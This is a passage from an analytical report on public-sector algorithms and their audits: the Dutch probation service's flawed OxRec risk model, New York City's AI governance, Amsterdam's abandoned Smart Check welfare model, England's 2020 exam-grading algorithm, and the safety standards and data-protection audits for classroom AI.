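The model also had problems that correct software would not have fixed. The original OxRec used 15 characteristics, and the Dutch version dropped two. One was severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which the Dutch test data did not cover. The developers therefore assumed that nobody had such an illness. Probation officers cannot change this in the software, so by the model's own logic it underestimates the risk for people who do.

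The other was migration background, which the service left out because using it would have been direct discrimination. The software instead gives everyone 30.75% of the points that the model assigns to a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. This reasonably estimates the average risk of a large group, but each individual's result is wrong by the model's own standard. The inspectors explained that the developers should have retrained the model without the two characteristics, because each parameter depends on all the others.

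The developers trained OxRec on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applies it to prisoners, but also to convicted people who never went to prison and to suspects who have not been convicted. The service also defines 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. In the Swedish data, for example, a person counted as having work if they earned a wage for at least four hours a month, whereas the Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after children.

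The developers' test on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 had already shown that the model transferred poorly. It greatly overestimated how many would reoffend, so the developers scaled down everyone's prediction by the same factor. This corrects the average but does not improve how well the model distinguishes reoffenders from others. The AUC, a common measure of that ability, is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which the inspectors rated "limited".

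### What the recalculation showed

To measure the combined effect of these faults, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the result for each combination twice, once with the published model, including the Dutch scaling, and once the way the probation service's software did. The two results always differed, though sometimes by less than a rounding error.

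| Service's result compared with the published model | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk underestimated | 75% of combinations | 58% of combinations |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

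The errors were smaller for violent reoffending because the two swapped formulas differ less for that type of offence, which suggests that the swap caused most of the error. A wrong percentage did not always change the category. For example, a person who scored 35% instead of the correct 37% was still rated "medium".

A tester with the published formula, a pocket calculator and one invented client would probably have noticed the mismatch in 2018, without needing 2.9 million calculations. The service did not have enough software tests to catch it, and its staff saw the percentages every day but could not see how the software had calculated them.

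### A fifth or a quarter

Published error rates differ. *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate's press release, stated that risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of recommendations. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system was wrong 20% of the time. The inspectors calculated error rates of about 21% for any reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending.

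The 21% is a share of the 2.9 million simulated combinations, not of recommendations or people. The simulation counts rare profiles as often as common ones, so the share among the service's real clients could be higher or lower. "Wrong" means that the software put a combination in a different category from the published model. The simulation doesn't test whether predictions came true, which would require following real people to see who reoffended.

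The same limitation affects the claim, in both the press release and the news report, that the software mostly underestimated risk. Three of OxRec's four categories for length of detention are six months or more. If the simulation weighted all four equally, about three quarters of its combinations describe people detained for at least six months, whose risk the swap understated. The service also scores many people who were never detained, whose risk the swap overstated. If they are more common among its clients than in the simulation, overestimates may have been more common too.

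### Proxies and human judgement

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because many people with a migration background live in certain neighbourhoods. The probation service answered that OxRec included no questions about ethnicity, and the minister replied that the score measured socio-economic status. Like DUO's assurances, these answers were about the inputs and included no measurement of the effects.

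The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both the neighbourhood score and income level as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use them only under strict conditions, including evidence that they substantially improve the predictions. The service had never tested whether they did. It had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, but such a small effect makes the score hard to justify as necessary. The inspectors concluded that the current use of the two variables was prohibited, though they did not measure whether OxRec treated people with a migration background worse.

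The service also maintained that OxRec only supported its staff, who made the final judgement. Its manuals were consistent with this, and officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons. But in a training podcast, officers heard that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The software showed the score immediately before asking for the officer's conclusion, which matched the score in 78% of cases.

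That figure alone does not measure how much the score influenced officers, since they might have reached the same conclusion without it. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said OxRec weighed as much as their own assessment, or settled doubtful cases. Others stressed that they still had to justify their conclusions in full. Five interviews are few, but an earlier university study also found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record influenced the final judgement most.

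The inspectors also examined three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences and found no faults in the software's calculations. Two of the three had never been validated on a Dutch population. The third, STATIC-99R, labels a risk of 19.6% or more as "high", whereas OxRec applies that word only to a risk of over 50% of any reoffending. Officers see no percentages for STATIC-99R, so they could easily misread the label.

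### The ministry and the service respond

The inspectorate told the probation service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the ministry sent the report to parliament. At the usual rate, staff would have run OxRec about 25,000 times in those seven months. State Secretary Van Bruggen (2026) defended the delay in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, her answers to questions from a member of parliament. She wrote that the service had needed time to agree on new working methods and could not responsibly have stopped earlier.

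The Ministry of Justice and Security's formal response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), accepted all the recommendations. While OxRec is out of use, officers rely on their structured assessment and have a colleague check it. The service has commissioned the missing data protection impact assessment and will verify all of the software before it resumes using the tool. It will also investigate the two possible proxies. The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. It also said that organisations under its responsibility had entered their high-risk AI systems and other influential algorithms in the public register since the end of 2025.

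The service's director, Jessica Westerik, called the findings "very confrontational", according to DutchNews.nl. She could not rule out that OxRec had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. The inspectors had not examined whether it had. The ministry said that nobody could, because advice always rests on human judgement, which no one can reconstruct afterwards.

This is a fair point about the advice, but not about the scores. The inspectors noted that the service could have retrained OxRec on data it had collected since 2018. If the service still has the answers that its staff entered, it could run past cases through the corrected formulas and count how many people received the wrong category. The recalculation would still leave out mental illness, but it would show how the swap and the drug parameter affected real people, and their lawyers would learn which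 cases to look at again. When asked directly whether she would investigate the consequences, Van Bruggen did not offer such a recalculation.

The service had also argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning, and had therefore done nothing to prepare for the AI Act. The inspectors replied that a system need not keep learning to count as AI under the Act. They classed OxRec as a high-risk AI system, for which most of the requirements will apply from August 2030. The incentive that the Court of Audit described in 2024 may operate before an organisation chooses a risk level, when it decides whether it has an AI system at all.

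### New York City in 2023 and 2026

New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli examined how New York City governed AI across its agencies. His first audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and a sample of agencies that included the police, the school system, child welfare services and the Department of Buildings. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reported his finding that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". Agencies had to report certain kinds of AI once a year, but they had no rules or guidance on how to use it.

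Such reporting can miss AI use by people who are not on an agency's staff, as the Department of Buildings shows. Its officials told the auditors that they had no AI policies because they did not use AI. But according to Forum, a local newspaper, the department allowed the inspectors who check the facades of buildings over six storeys to use AI tools to find defects, in addition to any hands-on inspection. The inspectors did not have to report using them. The department's answer was true of its own staff, but the department could not have said how many facade inspections had involved AI.

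DiNapoli made three recommendations: adopt a unified framework, identify the gaps in existing policy, and introduce policies to close them. He published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported that by April the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had "partially implemented" all three.

| | First audit, 2023 | Follow-up, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for using AI | None across the city | Preliminary guidance on generative AI; no requirements for approving tools and no definition of acceptable use |
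| Risk assessment | No effective framework | A process still in development, partly voluntary |
| Knowledge of tools in use | Annual reports on certain types | Annual reports continue; no complete inventory |
| Accuracy and bias | No effective framework | No finished procedures for monitoring either |

The city had also set up a steering committee and worked on definitions of AI, but the auditors found that agencies still disagreed about what the term covered. Each agency reports only what it considers AI, so this disagreement affects which systems are reported.

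According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), one recurring concern was the city's reliance on voluntary risk assessments and on agencies' own reports of their tools. The city's spokesperson replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is progress, but the longer list may still be incomplete, and an auditor would have to check it against a second source, such as purchasing records or the software on agencies' computers. The Dutch court could at least compare the register with a second count, although the organisations supplied both.

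Change also came faster in the Netherlands. The Dutch probation service withdrew OxRec seven months after the inspectors pointed to specific faults, while New York had not fully carried out any of the three recommendations after three years. A swapped formula is much easier to fix than the governance of AI across a whole city, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of which authority tried harder. But an agency may also find it easier to put off a recommendation to "implement policies" than one that names a fault in its code.

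The City Council has since passed laws creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse the tools that agencies use, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints, which the comptroller had found missing. The city was due to open the office by June 2026. By late summer, the budget included six positions for it, but the city had announced nothing further about its work.

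## Amsterdam tests a welfare fraud model and abandons it

DUO and the Dutch probation service used their risk scores for years before anybody measured the effects, but the city of Amsterdam tried to measure the effects of its model first. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, which picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, ran it on live applications in 2023 and then dropped it. It also let journalists check the results.

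### What Smart Check predicted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens every welfare application and can send doubtful ones to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or, in some cases, visit unannounced, and the investigation may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the Smart Check model to take over the first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors more often. It expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since recipients must repay any money they were not entitled to.

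The model gave each application a score for "investigation-worthiness", and the city sent those above 0.56 for a closer look. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes and other likely proxies.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that largely works by learning a separate curve for each input and adding up the results. This lets staff see how much each fact contributed to a score. During the pilot, staff used a checklist to record whether the three most important data points clearly indicated that an application was unlawful. These contributions do not show whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another, because measuring that requires outcomes for many people.

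The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The labels recorded whether city staff had considered a case worth investigating, so the model learned to predict their judgement rather than proven fraud. The city admitted that this labelling was subjective. If staff had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn the same bias.

### Which mistakes to share equally

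Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account by a newsroom that investigated the project, compares several measures of fairness. They give different answers about the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged applicants, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
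| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate because flags on them were more often mistaken.

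The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions.

This choice can leave applicants who did not need investigating with a different chance of being flagged depending on their group. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that did not need investigating. Dividing the share by the rate in the table gives a proportion of about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the false positive share to 14% in both groups, the chance of a flag for applicants who did not need investigating would have been 26% for Dutch applicants (14 / 53) and 35% for non-Dutch applicants (14 / 40). Where the proportions differ, no model that makes false flags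 can equalise both measures. The conflict matters less when few applicants in either group need investigating.

Lighthouse Reports goes further and argues that narrowing the gap in the false positive rate will invariably widen the gap in another measure. This claim is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

### The first test and the correction

The city ran the first version on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Measured by its false positive share, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

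The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so the model was less likely to treat facts common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

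After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The developers had not tried to correct any other gap, and the one between men and women remained. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already faced a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. But the corrected model passed by the measure the city had chosen, and internal tests showed it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

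Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that reweighting by nationality might help migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. According to Çapkurt's article on legal protection against risk profiling, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025), the model scored 1,582 applications and labelled 408 (26%) as worth investigating. Staff went through a six-question checklist for each of these before deciding whether to pass it to an enforcement specialist. The application form described the algorithm and included an option to opt out, which nobody used.

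| | Nationality | Sex | Selection of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often | The baseline |
| First version | Non-Dutch 30% more often; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men 14% more often | – |
| After reweighting | Western and non-Western almost equal | Men still more often | 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests |
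| Live pilot | Dutch nationals more often | Women 22% more often | More investigations; disputed whether better targeted |

The bias had reversed, and the model now erred in the same direction as the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation. Some of the reversal may have been chance, because the pilot was small. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in seven. On those assumptions, the pilot was only weak evidence that the corrected model was now biased against women, though it still gave the city good reason to doubt the model.

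The rise in investigations is easier to explain. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on those cases gives scores that are far too high for a population in which problems are rare. If the true share of investigation-worthy cases fell from 50% to 7% and nothing else changed, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that a case was worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it.

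Sources disagree about whether the model chose better than caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed. Çapkurt cites a January 2024 letter in which Rutger Groot Wassink, the city's alderman for social affairs, reported that the model selected such applications more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article, which came out of the same investigation, instead describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If the caseworkers made no selection of their own during the pilot, both sides were comparing it with an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

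In late November 2023, Groot Wassink told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The project team had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model.

### What the city published

The city had entered Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register in the spring of 2023, which most Dutch government bodies at the time did not do for their AI. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, it listed the data sources, the human checks and three impact assessments, and said it had relied on the Court of Audit's framework. It also made three claims about performance:

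| The city's claim in the register | What the pilot found |
|---|---|
| The model treats groups more equally than the current process on almost all sensitive characteristics | New gaps by sex and nationality; the city could not rule out bias |
| The model judges better than staff which applications to investigate | Disputed |
| Unnecessary investigations become less common | The number of investigations rose |

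These claims may have been a fair summary of the tests before the pilot. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the project, but left the claims in the present tense. The entry lists the model as "out of use" yet still includes the city's promise to decide after the pilot whether the new method is better for residents. A reader would learn that the model is no longer used but not that it failed, and might well conclude that the city had abandoned something that worked.

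The city's account of public participation is also incomplete. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city presents Smart Check as an example of working with citizens and credits the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, with "valuable input". It says the algorithm was "eventually discontinued", but leaves out that the council had asked the city to discontinue it in March 2022.

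### How outsiders could check the results

The pilot exposed the problem because the city recorded whether each flag was right, broke the mistakes down by group and had to make a decision at the end. The city's data protection officer, the consultancy Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission were among the reviewers who had approved the project beforehand, without such data from live use. *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (Janssen, 2025) describes the commission as an external, independent adviser that publishes its advice and minutes. It issued its advice on the welfare model in May 2023. Reviewers at that stage can catch a missing safeguard or a weak legal basis, but they could hardly have predicted that the bias would reverse.

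Journalists filed a public records request in January 2023. The city immediately handed over code and documents, and it later released several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' data, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. The totals covered eight demographic groupings at three stages, before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the newsroom knew of.

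The journalists used these figures to confirm the bias the city had reported. They also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city acknowledged that its bias analysis had not looked at parenthood.

The arrangement still required trusting the city, which could have sent false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the conclusions were the same. Better records of each test run would have let outsiders trace the differences.

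### A working safeguard, or a project to refuse?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw the project as a scientific test that the city was prepared to see fail. The record partly supports this view. The city ended the pilot after 1,582 applications, although its staff wanted to continue and it had already spent an estimated 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. An elected official made the decision and explained it to the council, which could have held him accountable for a bad decision.

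The rule for stopping was less impressive. The city had chosen its measure of fairness in advance, but it justified ending the project by saying that it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. If the city had set a maximum gap beforehand, along with the number of applications needed to measure it, it would have had a test that only a good model could pass. It had no such test, so the outcome depended heavily on who was alderman.

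The Participation Council had objected to the experiment before the city had any test results. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and members' comments led the developers to drop some variables, including age. After six months the council withdrew. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

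The pilot supports part of this objection. When few applications are fraudulent, even a decent model will flag many honest people, and Smart Check did increase the number of investigations. The members had also feared discrimination, though the pilot suggested bias against Dutch nationals and women rather than the migrants whom earlier Dutch systems had harmed. But their main argument was that the city should not profile people who apply for help, which is a political question that a bias test cannot settle. The city council had little chance to debate it, because councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month in which officials had planned to start the pilot.

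The city could also have learned much of this without putting applicants at risk. Its first test had no consequences for anyone, and neither did measuring the caseworkers' mistakes. A second such test, on applications from 2023, might well have revealed the new gaps and the excess flags before any flag could lead to an investigation. This is a stronger argument against the live pilot than against testing the model at all.

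Stopping the model did not make the screening fair either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Van der Vliet did not dispute this, and said her group had always called the existing process discriminatory. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the city council in 2024, describes plans for a new pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affected enforcement. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

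## England's 2020 exam grades and safety standards for classroom AI

Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, had to use its 2020 grading model on a whole national year group at once, whereas Amsterdam could test its model on 1,582 applications and then drop it. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled the summer's exams because of COVID-19, including A-levels, which most students take at 18 and which decide many university places, and GCSEs, which they take at 16. Students would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020).

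### How the model set grades

Ofqual's *Equalities report 2021* (2021) recounts that schools sent the exam boards, which award the qualifications, a grade for each student in each subject and a ranking of the students within each grade. Without adjustment, the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-levels at A or A*, the two highest grades, from about 25% in 2019 to 38%. Ofqual wanted the 2020 results to be comparable with other years', so it adjusted the teachers' grades with a statistical model.

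Like the DUO score, the model involved no machine learning. For each school and subject, it started from the grades of earlier students, over three years for A-levels. It then corrected for how well this year's class had done in earlier exams. If those earlier results were available for everybody, the formula was:

share at a grade = past share + (share expected from this class's earlier results − share expected from past classes' earlier results)

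The model assigned the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order, and a final step kept national results close to those of previous years. In larger classes, the model did not use the grades that teachers had proposed.

Suppose a school enters 20 students for chemistry, and none of its students has got an A in the subject in three years. Its best student this year has excellent GCSEs, and her teachers expect her to get an A.

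| Grade | Past share | Correction for this class | Predicted share | Students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | +2 points | 2% | 0.4, rounded to 0 |
| B | 10% | +3 points | 13% | 2.6, rounded to 3 |
| C | 30% | 0 | 30% | 6 |
| D | 40% | −3 points | 37% | 7.4, rounded to 7 |
| E | 20% | −2 points | 18% | 3.6, rounded to 4 |

She gets a B. Her GCSE results helped raise the class's prediction, but only as one student's among 20, and ranking her first made no difference because there was no A to give. The real calculation was more elaborate than this rounding, but it too may predict the class as a whole quite well and still be wrong about the one student who is unlike her predecessors.

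Small classes needed different treatment because the past grades of three or four students are a poor guide to the grades of the next three or four. For classes with about five entries or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' grades unchanged. For those with between five and 15, it blended the teachers' grades with the model's, and above 15 it used only the model's. If the chemistry student had been in a class of four, she would have kept her A.

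This was a reasonable response to thin data, but it favoured schools with small classes, since teachers' grades were generally higher. Private schools have more such classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

### Results and reversal

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Scotland had abandoned a similar adjustment two days earlier after protests. English students protested too, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual agreed to give each student the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The same rule applied to the GCSE results three days later. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned the following week.

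Teachers had been generous on average, so even a perfect model would have lowered many grades, and the 39.1% is therefore not an error rate. Nobody can now find out which students would have earned the higher grade in an exam.

### What Ofqual's own tests measured

Ofqual had tried to estimate the errors beforehand by using its model to predict the 2019 grades, which it already knew. Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), gives the results. Roughly 60% of the A-level predictions were exactly right, with large differences between subjects, and most of the others were one grade out. These figures overstated the model's accuracy. Teachers had not ranked students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks, which no teacher in 2020 could know.

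The equality tests had more favourable results. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compared teachers' grades with calculated ones and found similar adjustments across socio-economic groups. The model lowered better-off students' results more at A and A*, and poorer students' results more at lower grades. FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020) summarises a later analysis, which found that calculated grades would have kept the gaps between groups closer to those of earlier years than teachers' grades did.

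These tests compared results with the pattern of previous years, so a model that reproduces old gaps passes, whether or not the gaps were fair. Group averages also hide mistakes that cancel out. If the model gave one poor student a grade too low and another a grade too high, the average for poor students would not change, but the first student might still lose a university place.

Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that the replacement grades raised results most at schools with weaker past results, which it attributed to those schools having more room to rise. Grading was also more generous in some subjects than in others, and Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) said the regulator would have to even out these differences in 2021. The reversal protected students like the one in the chemistry class, but it made grades harder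 to compare.

### What outsiders could see, and when

By December 2020, Ofqual had published a great deal about the model, including its computer code, but most of it came too late to affect the results.

| When in 2020 | What became public |
|---|---|
| April and May | The aims of the adjustment, the decision to rely mainly on schools' past results, and the existence of an expert panel |
| July | Guidance telling families that Ofqual would standardise teachers' grades |
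| 13 August, results day | The full method and the accuracy tests |
| After results day | The comparison by socio-economic group |
| 21 August | The non-disclosure agreement for outside experts |
| By December | The computer code and the student-level equality analyses |

The *Guidance for teachers, students, parents and carers Summer 2020 Grades* (2020) discussed whether the model would take account of a school's recent improvement. Families therefore knew that a model would be used, but they could not calculate how it would affect any student's grades.

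The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, had offered help early, writing to Ofqual, the exam regulator, on 9 April 2020 (Witherspoon (2020), *RSS alerts Ofqual to the statistical issues relating to exam grading*). The society later proposed two of its fellows for Ofqual's technical advisory group because it thought the group had too few independent members. According to the society's complaint to the statistics regulator, Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement (Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), *Professor Deborah Ashby OBE and Sharon Witherspoon MBE (RSS) to Ed Humpherson*). The two fellows did not join the group.

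The two sides disagreed about what the agreement prohibited. The society feared that its members could not comment on the final model for years after the results, and its chief executive spoke of a five-year gag, as Civil Service World's *A-Level row* reported. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, replied that the agreement did "not preclude anyone from commenting on the model" and only protected confidential information from the group's discussions (Tes' *Exams crisis*). Taylor (2020) added that Ofqual had given the society assurances on 3 July. The society stood by its account in another letter three days later.

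Although the fellows could, on Taylor's reading, have criticised the method once Ofqual published it, on either reading they could not have told the public before results day what they had learned inside the group. They might have persuaded Ofqual privately, but students and schools would have had no earlier warning.

### Would earlier testing have changed the result?

Outsiders had already found some weaknesses without seeing the model. A week before the results, the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment 2020 exams in UK* (2020) criticised the heavy reliance on schools' past results. It also pointed out that teachers' rankings were uncertain, especially in the middle of a class, and that statistical techniques could account for this.

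If Ofqual had published the method and the 2019 tests in June, anyone with a spreadsheet could have worked through a case like the chemistry class. Analysts could also have estimated how much private schools would gain from the rule for small classes. Ofqual would have had several weeks to soften that rule or create a better appeal route for students whose record was far above their school's. The formula contained no personal information, although testing it with real students' data would have required a secure arrangement.

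However, no outside tester could have resolved the underlying conflict. The government wanted stable national results, the teachers' grades were much higher, and the exams that would have distinguished one student from another had not taken place. Any model that met the government's aim had to lower many grades on weak evidence about individual students. Scotland's reversal was a clear warning, but England still went ahead two days later. Earlier testing would probably have improved the model, though it is less likely to have saved it. It might also have forced ministers to choose between stable grades and teachers' judgement before universities had acted on the results.

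### Standards for generative AI in classrooms

Schools now use software from many suppliers, and some of it includes generative AI, which produces text or images on request. In January 2025, the Department for Education, England's education ministry, published safety expectations for such products. The department's *Generative AI* (2025) described outcomes and did "not prescribe specific approaches". The current version, *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January 2026 and is called "standards". It adds sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

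Some of the new requirements are specific enough for a teacher to check in a few minutes. Learner-facing products should avoid phrases such as "I think", except in short role-plays with a teaching purpose. They should offer hints before answers and give a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. They should also end a session at a time limit that the learner cannot bypass. Other requirements concern the supplier's conduct, which a school cannot observe.

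| Requirement | What a school could do | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Filter harmful content | Try forbidden requests in several languages, with misspellings and late in a long conversation | How the filter handles requests nobody tried |
| Log prompts and responses | Send a list of known prompts and look for each one in the log | Whether the supplier keeps other copies |
| Alert the safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection | Type an invented disclosure and time the alert | Whether the product recognises a child's less obvious wording |
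| Not use learners' work for commercial purposes without permission | Read the contract and privacy notice | Whether the supplier trains models on the work anyway |
| Test new versions before release | Ask for the results | Whether the tests were adequate |
| Involve experts in child development | Check that the supplier has published its records | Whether the experts changed anything |

Even the filtering test has limits. If a school tried 50 harmful requests and the product blocked them all, the true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the requests resemble what pupils would type. If the school found two failures, the supplier could accept the result and still say that its filter met the standard, because the standards require products to block such content "effectively and reliably" but set no pass mark.

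The logging requirement lets teachers see what the system did with their own pupils, evidence that Ofqual's critics did not have. It also means that suppliers collect more data about children. Products should report how long each learner uses them, how often learners let the system do their thinking and how much personal engagement learners show. The department tells suppliers to store only the data needed for monitoring and to use it for nothing else, but schools cannot easily check whether suppliers comply.

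No outside body has to check a product against the standards. The department makes the supplier that works with the school responsible for assurance, including for parts of the product that other companies built. Laws on data protection and online safety still apply, but England has no equivalent of the EU's classification of some educational AI as high-risk. An MP asked whether schools and parents had to be told about, and consent to, AI features built into platforms such as Google's. A minister answered that any use by pupils should be "carefully considered and assessed" and referred to the standards (Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026)).

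Suppliers have therefore assessed themselves. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which says 2,300 schools use its platform for teachers, published a table of how it met each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the department develop the standards. Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards* made a similar declaration for Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of lesson materials. Both may be accurate, and a supplier that publicly addresses every requirement gives schools claims they can question. But these are first-party checks, made by people with an interest in the result.

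### Audits of software already in schools

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has checked such assurances, though on privacy rather than on the AI standards. Its *Edtech examined* (2026) reports on audits of 28 suppliers in 2024 and 2025. The audits covered record systems, safeguarding tools and classroom apps, but not generative AI assistants. The suppliers estimated that more than 85% of UK schools used the audited record systems.

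Turner, in *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children’s Data*, gives the main results:

- Almost 70% of suppliers decided for themselves how to use some of the children's data, for example to develop products, without recognising the legal duties this created.
- Around 70% could not show that schools or children had authorised these extra uses, which included training or testing AI functions.
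- Almost 90% had incomplete records of what they did with the data.
- Around 70% did not specify clearly how long they kept it, or kept it for longer than they could justify.

Most suppliers had described themselves as processors, which only follow a school's instructions. The auditors checked what the companies did and found that description partly wrong for most of them. A school that read only the contract would often have missed this, because many contracts did not mention the extra uses of data.

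The suppliers had volunteered for the audits. Companies with something to hide may be less likely to volunteer, so the rest of the market could well be worse. But the audits covered only 28 of as many as 1,200 suppliers in England, which is too few to be sure. The ICO received no evidence of actual harm to children. It made 596 recommendations, and suppliers accepted 98% of them, but only a second visit would establish whether they had carried them out.

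The regulator did not name the suppliers. In June 2025 it had already refused a request for the names and results of those it audited in 2024 (ICO, *IC-393131-T1Y4*, 2025). Jen Persson, who runs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that schools would be "none the wiser" about which products had broken the law (*Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*). The British Educational Suppliers Association, the trade body, stressed the good practice the auditors had found and the sector's willingness to be open.

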